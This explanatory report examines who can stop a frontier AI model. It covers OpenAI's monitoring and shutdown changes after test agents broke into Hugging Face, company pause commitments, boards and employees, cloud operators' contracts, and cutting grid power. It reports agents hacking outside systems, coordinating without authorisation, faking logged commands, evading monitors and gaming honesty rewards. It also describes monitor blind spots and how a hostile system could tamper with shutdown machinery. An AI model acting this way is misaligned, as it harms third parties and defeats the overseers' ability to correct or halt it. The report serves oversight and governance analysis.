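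On either reading, the bottleneck seems to have been knowledge rather than control of the computers. OpenAI had the authority and the machines, and on July 5 it had shown that it could take a compromised service offline within hours. But it lacked information, and when some of its staff did have it, they misjudged it.

### The 30-minute rules

OpenAI already had automated monitors that check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working, for signs of cheating or sabotage. It used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but not on the tests that went wrong. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that nobody monitored by default. This gap is strange because developers deliberately run capable models with fewer safeguards when testing hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before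 Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also broke into real systems during pre-release tests.

OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its more powerful Astra models, it requires monitoring whenever they use tools. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds something worrying. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and the people paged can end the experiment. They have another 30 minutes, counted from when the page goes out, to identify a false alarm before OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

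A pause should therefore follow a serious finding within about an hour. If the same limits had applied to the alert of July 19, responders would have paused the runs by 13:03 at the latest, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets. That would have saved four and a half hours, and noticing the problem earlier could have saved far more.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That would have been before 04:38 on July 10, at least nine days and seven hours before the real alert. If staff had then taken their full 30 minutes and paused the runs at once, the agents would have stopped within about 53 hours of reaching the internet, instead of more than 281. The agents would not yet have found the credentials they used to break into Hugging Face, which they found at 09:41 that morning.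 A page that late could still have come after an earlier break-in, on July 9, to a test application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal.

The estimate is plausible but somewhat optimistic. OpenAI improved its monitoring methods while studying this incident, and a monitor usually does better on a case its developers have already seen. The estimate also depends on the agents leaving accurate records of what they did. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained successful small-scale faking, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. OpenAI says, however, that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its monitors read.

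Paging responders also doesn't guarantee that they will stop a run. On June 27, responders received the alert, correctly identified its source, and let the run continue. The 30-minute rule depends on whether an alert is false. The June alert flagged real scanning, but staff had an explanation that made it seem acceptable. The rule could fail in the same way if responders can dismiss an alert because "this is just the hacking test." OpenAI is writing a list of behaviors that must be escalated, including unauthorized coordination between agents, which would have covered the message board.

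In August, OpenAI described several other changes that were still unfinished. It was building software to end a test automatically if the people paged don't respond within a short period. That would help when nobody answers, but in June somebody answered and gave the wrong advice. OpenAI's longer-term goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. Another tool is meant to find and halt all tests across the company that are of a given type or use a given kind of agent. It could shorten searches like the one for leftover tests, which lasted until July 29. OpenAI was also setting clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve a restart, and its safety committees were reviewing the changes.

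After the incident, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

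## Who inside a developer can order a stop, and would they?

An on-call engineer at a frontier developer can stop a single experiment within minutes. Senior leaders decide whether to halt work on a model across the company or withdraw a product, and they usually take longer. It is less certain whether they would order a stop. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training for weeks in 2026 without a government order, but mostly after their models had broken into other people's systems.

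### On-call staff and automatic stops

Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, a few people on night duty can interrupt a very expensive run, and they now have a faster way to do it. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system of that name that tracks research jobs in which a model produces output. The system stops the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how it works. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model under study. If it finds a problem, it either alerts staff or pauses the job itself by sending the job's ID to Control Room. Each job needs permission whenever it requests more output from the model, and the software running the model refuses the next request from a job on the stop list. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores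 permissions for a short time. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service is back, so an agent couldn't keep running by disabling the switch.

Thirty-five seconds is about 1% of the roughly one hour that OpenAI allows for raising and assessing an alert. A central list of jobs might have helped the company more in July than a faster switch.

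Control Room also has a gap at pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from existing text. Refusing the model's output stops reinforcement learning, which can't continue without it, but pretraining doesn't depend on that output, so engineers would probably have to cancel the job in the usual way. Developers have separate arrangements for taking customer-facing models offline.

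Some stops now happen without a person ordering them. OpenAI automatically halts the work if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar tool for its tests. When a model tries to break out of the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the tool blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person. Anthropic also uses a modified version in its reinforcement learning.

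Such tools respond almost instantly, but only to cases they detect. Axios reports that Anthropic tested an earlier monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten tests, and only eight were caught every time. The new tool looks for more conspicuous behavior, so it may well do better.

Even with a good monitor, people who have the power to stop something can misjudge whether they should. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, which left those tasks in use for longer. OpenAI's responders made a similar mistake in June when they let the hacking test continue.

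### Safety leads and committees

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's safety leaders, assesses how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards are good enough. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's rules for severe risks, the group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone the chief executive appoints makes the final decision.

The process suits a planned release better than an emergency. Staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, and the group can ask for more research before it makes a recommendation. Under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. That is reasonable when there is time to correct a mistake, but in July OpenAI started with a narrow stop and had to widen it several times.

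Senior staff can still reach a conclusion quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, describes test results from the previous few days for Astra, a then-unreleased model. The night before publication, the company concluded from these results that it couldn't rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its framework.

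Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or deploy a model, based on the company's risk assessments. On paper, the officer's power to withhold approval is stronger than the Safety Advisory Group's right to advise. But approval normally comes before a new step begins, and the officer's listed duties don't include halting a model that is already running.

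### Promises to pause

Anthropic used to have the clearest promise to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the promise as covering deployment too. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

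People disagree about how binding the old promise was. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one participant recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had said the policy bound the company.

The version of July 2026 contains a narrower promise: "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this." It applies to models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or that coincide with a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automated research. Even then, Anthropic commits to a delay in only two situations:

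- Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- All competitors with such models have strong safety measures. Anthropic will then delay until its own are at least as good.

Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which may well be when a pause matters most. In other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer.

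OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires adequate safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release. Its table of danger levels calls for a halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards, the framework lets OpenAI relax its own, provided that OpenAI announces the change, remains more protective than the other developer, and doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. OpenAI's governance framework (2026), published in May to cover Californian and European rules, leaves these commitments in place.

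OpenAI had expected to update its framework's rules before any model became Critical, but on August 18, eleven days after the warning about Astra, it was still promising to revise them. The halt was partial. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that many Astra jobs remained paused until they met new security requirements, while others were running. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical and announced its release, with stronger protections, on September 3, 27 days after the warning.

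Three other developers published comparable rules in 2025. Google DeepMind's September version relied mainly on advance approval, with an internal body judging whether the case for a model's safety was adequate. Meta's rules called for development to stop if a model posed a critical risk that the company couldn't reduce. The rules from xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, came closest to an emergency order, providing for a temporary full shutdown if letting a system run would materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophe.

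None of these clauses sets a deadline in hours or days, or names the person who must give the order. Where a chief executive has the final say, the speed of a companywide halt depends largely on how quickly staff can reach and convince that person.

### Stops that developers chose

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. On Sunday night, after seeing enough complaints, staff changed the model's instructions, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. Switching the model off would have been faster, but ChatGPT's users would have lost the service. Three months later, xAI took 16 hours to withdraw an update that led Grok to post antisemitic messages on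 the social network X.

The 2026 cases involve models in training or testing. Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from producing output in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided job by job what else could resume. OpenAI says it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.

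Anthropic announced its own pause on August 31. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in training unreleased models. Anthropic describes a narrower pause, covering the reinforcement learning tasks it considered riskier, and says most of this training had resumed by the time of the announcement. It also suspended outsiders' hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly suspended its own tests, while it added protections.

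Two earlier decisions at Anthropic are better evidence that a developer will act on a warning sign. In February, staff noticed that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was addressing notes to a "reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to collect rewards for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic threw away three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. In April, it froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. Training apparently continued during the freeze, based on Anthropic's description. Anthropic made both decisions months before it reported any break-ins.

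### Revenue, rivals and reputation

A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up or get further ahead. Nolan notes that customers may leave for a more capable model, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of about a trillion dollars. The best evidence that competition matters is that Anthropic, a company known for caution, gave up a promise to pause because it expected other developers not to pause.

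But a disaster could cost a developer far more than a pause. Victims could sue, and a company about to sell shares has a strong incentive to show investors that it controls its models. Nolan describes the two companies as competing to appear more attentive to safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI has also added ongoing monitoring, which it estimates increases the computing needed to run the monitored models by roughly 20%.

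Employees add to the pressure. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. Some in the industry credited the letter for the pauses in training, though the break-ins are at least as good an explanation. The letter also supports the view that competition makes leaders hesitate to stop, since companies that felt free to slow down alone would need the government's help less.

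The pauses of 2026 show that leaders will give up training time, but they are little evidence of whether leaders would give up current revenue. Neither company withdrew an existing product from paying customers as part of these pauses. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI had an earlier version to offer instead. Among the 2026 cases here, only the government letter in June led a developer to withdraw models from customers. Leaders are therefore probably quick to stop a research run that has already done harm, but slower to withdraw a bestselling model on a suspicion. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", whereas these pauses were ad hoc decisions.

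### What happened when OpenAI's board used its authority

A board can overrule or dismiss a chief executive who refuses to halt a model. On November 17, 2023, the directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and they needed no one else's consent to do so. The dispute was about trust rather than a dangerous model, and the directors said that Altman had not been consistently candid with them.

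Over the weekend, employees and investors pressed for Altman's return. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and main supplier of computing power, then offered to hire him and any colleagues who wanted to join him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him there. Less than five days after dismissing him, the board agreed to take him back, and most of its members left. The Verge Today (2026) attributes his return to pressure from staff and Microsoft.

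If the same board had ordered a training run stopped, it would have needed engineers to cancel the job or Microsoft to shut off the machines. The employees might have refused, and Microsoft could have offered them a place to continue the work. A halt with a clear safety reason might have met less resistance than the sudden, poorly explained dismissal of a popular chief executive. Still, the case shows that formal authority counts for little when the people who run the machines reject the decision. It only partly supports the claim about compute, because the employees' threat to leave probably mattered as much as Microsoft's data centers.

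OpenAI's board now has a Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the company's safety practices. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California in 2025, the committee can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk limits would allow it. Whether it can also halt a training run or the use of a model available only to employees is less clear, and the agents in July were running in an internal test.

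Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can appoint a majority of its directors. Under the scaling policy, the trust receives regular briefings, can request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. To force a halt against the chief executive's wishes, it would probably have to act through the directors, which would be too slow for an incident that develops over hours.

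### When safety staff are overruled

An employee who can't persuade the developer to stop can refuse to take part, resign or report the danger. A refusal has an immediate effect only if the work depends on that person, or if many colleagues join in, as OpenAI employees did in 2023. California law protects employees who refuse to do something illegal, but training a dangerous model may not be illegal.

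Resignation removes a critic from the company and may bring public attention. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had taken second place to products, but OpenAI carried on. At the time, former employees who criticized OpenAI risked losing their shares in the company. OpenAI withdrew that threat after it became public. Anthropic now promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns.

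Both companies also have internal channels for reporting breaches of their safety rules. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports and lets staff choose among several recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. It promises to investigate promptly and to notify the board promptly of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. It updates the board on other reports every quarter.

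The most specific legal protection in the United States is California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, the developer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting. In the European Union, general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

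These whistleblower laws protect people who pass on information. They don't give an employee the right to cancel a training run against orders, and someone who did so probably couldn't rely on them for protection. Reporting to an authority may still lead to a halt, but the authority has to investigate and decide first.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work on its premises in autumn 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names the evaluators as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They examine whether OpenAI's models behave as intended and whether its safeguards and monitoring work. The published terms cover the scope of each assessment, how disputes are settled and how results are published. As far as these terms show, the evaluators cannot pause a run. They publish independently, though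 OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

Outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports have a similar role and work even more slowly. Anthropic sends them a report within a week of giving it to the board and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. A public warning could come as late as 37 days after the board received the report, even if everyone kept to schedule.

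A developer has reasons not to give evaluators a switch. They might order too many stops, because they would be blamed for a missed danger while a false alarm would hurt the developer. Their accounts would also give attackers another way to disrupt the company. Giving evaluators the right to trigger a short pause, which the developer could lift after an investigation, would limit both problems. A system like Control Room could probably carry out their request as easily as an employee's. Without that right, an evaluator who sees an agent escaping has to persuade someone on OpenAI's staff to stop it.

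## Can a cloud or data-center operator stop a customer's model?

An operator can usually switch off a customer's machines within minutes, but it seldom knows what a model running on them is doing, and its contract may not allow it to act on suspicion. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their machines, spread their work across several operators, so each can stop only the part it hosts.

### Who runs the machines

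In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates how much computing power five US developers used at the end of 2025, measured in equivalent Nvidia H100 GPUs.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | Main owners of the machines |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
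| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | SpaceX |

OpenAI and Anthropic account for 48% of the total, so companies separate from the developers run the machines behind roughly half of this computing power. The estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

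At Google, Meta and SpaceX, the developer and the operator are parts of the same company. Data-center staff could switch off the machines, but they would be defying their own employer if its leadership had refused to halt the model (situation B). These companies do rent a little capacity, though. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX leases some to Google and that Meta has signed deals with cloud companies.

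Anthropic has committed to pay three cloud providers at least $276.2 billion, according to filings for its planned share sale (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Google will get $121.3 billion (44%), Amazon $110.0 billion (40%) and Microsoft $44.9 billion (16%). These commitments are for future years, so they are only a loose guide to who runs Anthropic's models today.

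SpaceX has recently become another large supplier. Anthropic has agreed to pay it up to $120.5 billion over terms that extend into 2029, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The monthly bill will be about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Anthropic spent less than $1.9 billion a month on computing from all suppliers combined in the second quarter of 2026, based on the quarterly figure in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

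OpenAI's supply chain has more layers. CoreWeave (2025), a cloud company that specializes in AI, put its contracts with OpenAI at about $22.4 billion, covering both training and deployment. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, so CoreWeave can supply only a fraction of what OpenAI uses. At a large campus in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe built the data center, Oracle runs the machines, and OpenAI uses them. Anyone trying to halt a run there would first have to find out which of the three could do it fastest.

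### What an operator can switch off

A cloud provider rents out computers that it manages, and it has several ways to stop a customer:

- **Suspend the account.** The provider's login system then refuses the customer's commands. Machines that are already running may need a separate order.
- **Revoke keys.** Software on the machines loses access to stored data, so a training run can't load new batches or save checkpoints.
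- **Cancel the job.** This works only if the provider runs the scheduling software.
- **Isolate the network.** Cutting the machines off from the internet contains an agent. Cutting them off from one another stops a training run in lockstep. Either way, the machines stay on and investigators can examine them.
- **Switch off servers or racks.** Servers in data centers usually have a small separate controller through which the provider can turn them off remotely, whatever the main processor is doing.

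CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, is for "bare metal", meaning that CoreWeave supplies whole servers and OpenAI installs and manages its own software on them. CoreWeave therefore probably can't cancel a single job, but it has repair staff in the building who could disconnect or switch off the servers. If it didn't know which servers a dangerous model was using, it would have to stop more of them than necessary.

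The operator has the most control when it sells access to the model itself. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer other developers' models through their own services, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may lack operational control over the machines involved. The cloud provider can close this kind of service without affecting the developer's training machines. Amazon withdrew Anthropic's models in June 2026, during the government letter episode.

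A data-center landlord has far fewer options than a cloud provider. In colocation, the landlord supplies space, power and cooling, while the tenant owns the servers and keeps the passwords. The landlord can cut power to a room, which stops everything in it and leaves no time to save a checkpoint, but it can't revoke a key or shut down a single model. It also knows less about the tenant's activity, perhaps little more than how much electricity the tenant uses and who enters the building.

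Anthropic's newest arrangement, a program called Anthropic Direct, falls somewhere between renting from a cloud provider and renting from a landlord. Partners find the land and power, provide the buildings and manage the data centers, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity for about $125 billion over five years. The partners will have most of a cloud provider's powers if they also administer the servers, but will be closer to landlords if Anthropic does.

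### What an operator can see

Cloud providers know which machines a customer has reserved and for how long, how much data moves between those machines and in and out of the data center, and how much energy the machines use. Some also record how busy each chip is. They don't collect the customer's code, data or training settings, according to *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026).

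An operator can tell from such records that 10,000 chips are working hard, but not whether the model on them is writing software for a bank or hacking into a bank's systems. Strange outgoing traffic might reveal an attack, but agents that search the web and use other companies' software produce a lot of outgoing traffic on a normal day.

Contracts further limit what operators can see. CoreWeave may collect only statistics on its service's performance, such as uptime, error rates, use of capacity and security events, and these must not reveal OpenAI's data. Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2026), promises not to look at customers' content except to provide or maintain the service or to comply with the law or a binding government order. Customers have good reasons to insist on these limits, since a developer's weights are among its most valuable secrets and several operators build competing models.

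An operator therefore usually learns of a dangerous model from somebody else. The CoreWeave contract requires OpenAI to report security incidents that affect CoreWeave's service or systems within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. That is slow for an emergency, given that Hugging Face needed less than 58 hours in July to remove OpenAI's agents completely from its systems. The clause apparently wouldn't apply if an agent attacked only targets outside CoreWeave.

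### Finding large training jobs

Operators can detect the size of a training run more easily than the behavior of a model. This could matter if a government banned or paused training above a certain scale and a developer carried on in secret. The developer might split the run into pieces that each look harmless, as a money launderer splits a large deposit. Seferis and Fist call this "compute structuring" and argue that cloud providers could detect it with data they mostly already have.

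In their method, the provider first compares each job with three thresholds: the total number of calculations, calculations per second, and the rate at which servers exchange data. A job counts as training if it exceeds all three or if the customer declares it to be training, and as potential training if it exceeds one or two. For a legal limit of 10²⁶ calculations, the researchers suggest setting the first threshold a hundred times lower, at 10²⁴, so that the provider also notices parts of a run split into smaller jobs.

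The provider then adds up the calculations across a customer's suspicious jobs. It includes jobs that ran one after another, since each could have continued from the last one's checkpoint. It combines jobs that ran at the same time only if they exchanged a lot of data, because copies of a model that train together have to share their updates. If a total exceeds the legal limit, or the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, the provider flags the customer for inspection.

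Disguising a training run doesn't help much against this method. A developer can add fake internet traffic to make training look like deployment, but it can't remove calculations that the training needs. The method fails if the pieces of a training run can train almost independently and share very little data. Experiments have reduced the data exchanged by a factor of about 500, but they used small models on four servers. Seferis and Fist think the remaining traffic from a frontier run would still be large enough to notice.

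The argument is convincing for traditional pretraining, though Seferis and Fist didn't test the method on real workloads. They treat training that exchanges data with the outside world as suspicious because a normal run doesn't need to. This sign is less reliable for reinforcement learning, where copies of the model may use online tools during training. A developer could also split a run among several providers. To detect that, the providers would have to share records with one another or with a regulator, which they do only to a limited extent.

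Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, suggest that providers could share less customer information by using a cryptographic technique called private set intersection. A provider would learn only whether a customer close to the limit was also using a lot of computing power elsewhere. Heim and Egan also want providers to verify the identity of their largest customers, because a developer could otherwise get around a per-customer limit by posing as several customers.

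An operator can detect a large training run quickly. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at a precision common in training, so 100,000 of them could pass the 10²⁴ threshold in under three hours and reach 10²⁶ in just under 12 days. The operator would know even sooner that a customer had reserved 100,000 chips. But most frontier developers routinely do very large training runs, so a run's size gives the operator no reason to stop it unless a rule forbids runs of that size.

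### What the contracts allow

Amazon's standard terms give it a fairly free hand, while CoreWeave has signed most of its discretion away.

| | AWS standard terms, June 2026 | CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension because the customer endangers others | Yes, if AWS reasonably finds a security risk to a third party | No |
| Other grounds for suspension | Risk to AWS or its customers, possible fraud or liability, serious breach, nonpayment, insolvency | Binding official order, agreed outage, force majeure, nonpayment, OpenAI's own request |
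| Notice of suspension | Can take effect as soon as AWS gives notice | CoreWeave must tell OpenAI as soon as it learns of a cause, if the law allows |
| Fees during suspension | AWS may keep charging | OpenAI generally stops paying |
| Ending the contract | 30 days' notice without a reason, or at once in some cases | Only for insolvency or a serious breach that OpenAI fails to fix, and never for unlawful use |
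| Limit on liability | What the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months | Amount not public; no limit for gross negligence or willful misconduct |

Under the AWS terms, AWS could clearly suspend a customer whose agent attacks another company, and it could act at once. Neither side owes the other anything for lost profits, so a mistaken suspension would cost AWS relatively little. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, records the same right to suspend for a serious breach in the August 2026 version. But a customer as large as Anthropic has probably negotiated its own contract, which may be more like OpenAI's.

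If CoreWeave learned from a victim that OpenAI's agents were carrying out an attack, the contract would give it no right to suspend or terminate the service over unlawful use. It could only ask OpenAI to cover the cost of resulting claims. CoreWeave could try to invoke the force majeure clause, which covers unforeseeable events beyond its control, but that clause seems to be for events that prevent it from providing the service. Deliberately switching off the machines without a permitted reason might count as willful misconduct, and CoreWeave could then face unlimited liability for OpenAI's lost revenue.

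If OpenAI wants to stop (situation A), it can ask CoreWeave to suspend the service. If OpenAI refuses, CoreWeave needs a court or law enforcement order that expressly requires the suspension, or a binding demand from an agency with authority over CoreWeave. A government letter addressed only to OpenAI would probably not be enough. CoreWeave would also have to help OpenAI challenge a court or law enforcement order if OpenAI wished, and restore the service as soon as it reasonably could.

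If OpenAI has lost control (situation C), the result depends on whether its staff can still reach CoreWeave and prove who they are. An agent with stolen credentials might send CoreWeave a message withdrawing the request. The two companies could prevent this by agreeing in advance on a phone number and a code word that they never store on the machines in question.

SpaceX has publicly claimed a broader right over Anthropic. Willison quotes Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, as reserving the right to "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison assumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm. Fortune (2026) points out that the condition appeared in a post on X but not in the formal press release. It isn't clear whether the contract contains it.

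The terms Anthropic has disclosed allow only a much slower exit. Neither company can give notice to end the first of their two agreements before January 2027, or the second before March, and the notice period is 90 days. Musk has also given a commercial reason for wanting the machines back. In The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, he says SpaceX might need the capacity if computing power becomes very scarce, though he promises Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp".

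### Two customers that lost their service

The best-known case of a cloud provider cutting off a customer is AWS's suspension of Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. The case did not involve an AI model. From mid-November 2020, AWS repeatedly sent Parler examples of posts that encouraged violence. Three days after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, AWS told Parler that it would suspend its account just before midnight on January 10, about 30 hours later, and Parler went offline on schedule.

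AWS could have acted immediately but chose to give notice, so the 30 hours don't measure how fast a cloud provider can stop a customer. It also said it would preserve Parler's data and help with a move. AWS took much longer to decide, nearly eight weeks from the first warnings or three days from the attack. Anyone could read Parler's posts, an advantage AWS would lack with an AI model. Parler sued, and on January 21 a federal judge declined to order AWS to restore the service.

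Microsoft took longer when it couldn't see what the customer was doing. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review on August 15. On September 25, 50 days after the report, it announced that it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry.

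Microsoft said it had reviewed its own business records without looking at the customer's content. The records showed that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft acknowledged that the journalists' sources had information it couldn't access because of its privacy commitments. An earlier Microsoft review, published in May, had found no evidence that the Israeli military was using its technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft had the machines and the contractual right to act throughout, but it needed the newspaper's reporting to identify what to investigate.

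The delay also apparently gave the customer time to move the data that concerned Microsoft before the company disabled the services. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Dutch data center within days of the August article and planned to put them on AWS.

Neither company faced an emergency that grew worse by the minute, so both could probably act faster if an AI agent were attacking hospitals. There seems to be no public case of an operator cutting off a frontier developer on its own initiative.

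### Who loses money

An operator could lose a lot of revenue by stopping a leading developer. At Anthropic's rate of $3.1 billion a month, a one-day suspension could cost SpaceX about $100 million if Anthropic didn't have to pay for that day. A single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily find other users for the capacity. That would soften the loss of a customer, but SpaceX would struggle to rent out the machines during an emergency pause of a few hours.

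Ownership ties make operators more reluctant to stop a customer's model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic and use its models, so a long halt to those models would hurt them as shareholders and as customers. In CoreWeave's case, the customer received stock in the operator, with OpenAI getting $350 million of CoreWeave shares as part of their first deal (CoreWeave, 2025).

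Most of these operators also compete with the developers they host. Anthropic warns in its filing that its suppliers could put their own computing needs first and use what they learn about its business. A Google or SpaceX executive who ordered a halt of Anthropic's models would be suspected, perhaps unfairly, of sabotaging a rival. Developers therefore have good reason to want a contract like OpenAI's, under which the operator waits for an official order, although the operator then has to wait even when it is right that a model should be stopped.

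### Moving to another operator

A developer cut off by one operator may be able to continue with another. Anthropic has spent years building software that distributes its work among different clouds and kinds of chip. The software is meant to save money and avoid dependence on one supplier, but it would also reduce the effect of a suspension. If the model was already in use, the remaining operators could handle its requests, up to their capacity. A training run would be harder to move because the developer would need a checkpoint stored elsewhere, thousands of available chips in one place and, if the chips were of another type, software that runs on them.

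A developer cut off by its operator would struggle mainly to find spare capacity elsewhere. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, so a developer that needs hundreds of thousands of chips has few places to get them. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) points out in *Anthropic, Amended* that Anthropic's SpaceX agreements could end before the replacement capacity is ready. If SpaceX shut off its machines tomorrow, Anthropic would probably have to ration its models or delay training, but it could keep a model running.

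Other operators may also refuse to help. Parler's chief executive expected the site to be offline for up to a week, but several companies declined to host it, and it took five weeks to return. A developer with a dangerous model might also be refused if the danger were public. If only the first operator knew, the others would have no reason to turn the developer away.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX might all have to act to halt all of Anthropic's hosted models against its will, and the halt would take as long as the slowest of them took. They would also need to agree that the danger was real. Companies that jointly cut off a competitor without a government order could expect an antitrust lawsuit, so their lawyers would probably want an order first.

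## Would cutting the electricity work?

Cutting the grid connection would stop some AI training clusters almost at once, but most data centers have batteries and generators that could keep them running for a day or more. It is also doubtful that anyone in the United States could lawfully order the cut in time. In an October 2026 white paper for Brown University, Colgan and colleagues call grid power "at best a weak backstop".

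### When someone would want to cut the power

Disconnecting the grid is the last of the escalating measures that Colgan and colleagues describe, and some of the earlier ones already look unreliable. In tests, agents have shown signs of evading monitoring, and they have used accounts unknown to their operators. A court order could compel an unwilling data-center operator to comply, but it would take time. Cutting every network path requires action by many private companies, and the legal powers to compel them are untested or ill-suited.

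Cutting the electricity matters only if all of the earlier steps fail. Colgan and colleagues argue that these failures could coincide because a hostile system would try to cause them all together, for instance by tampering with the computers that would carry out a shutdown order.

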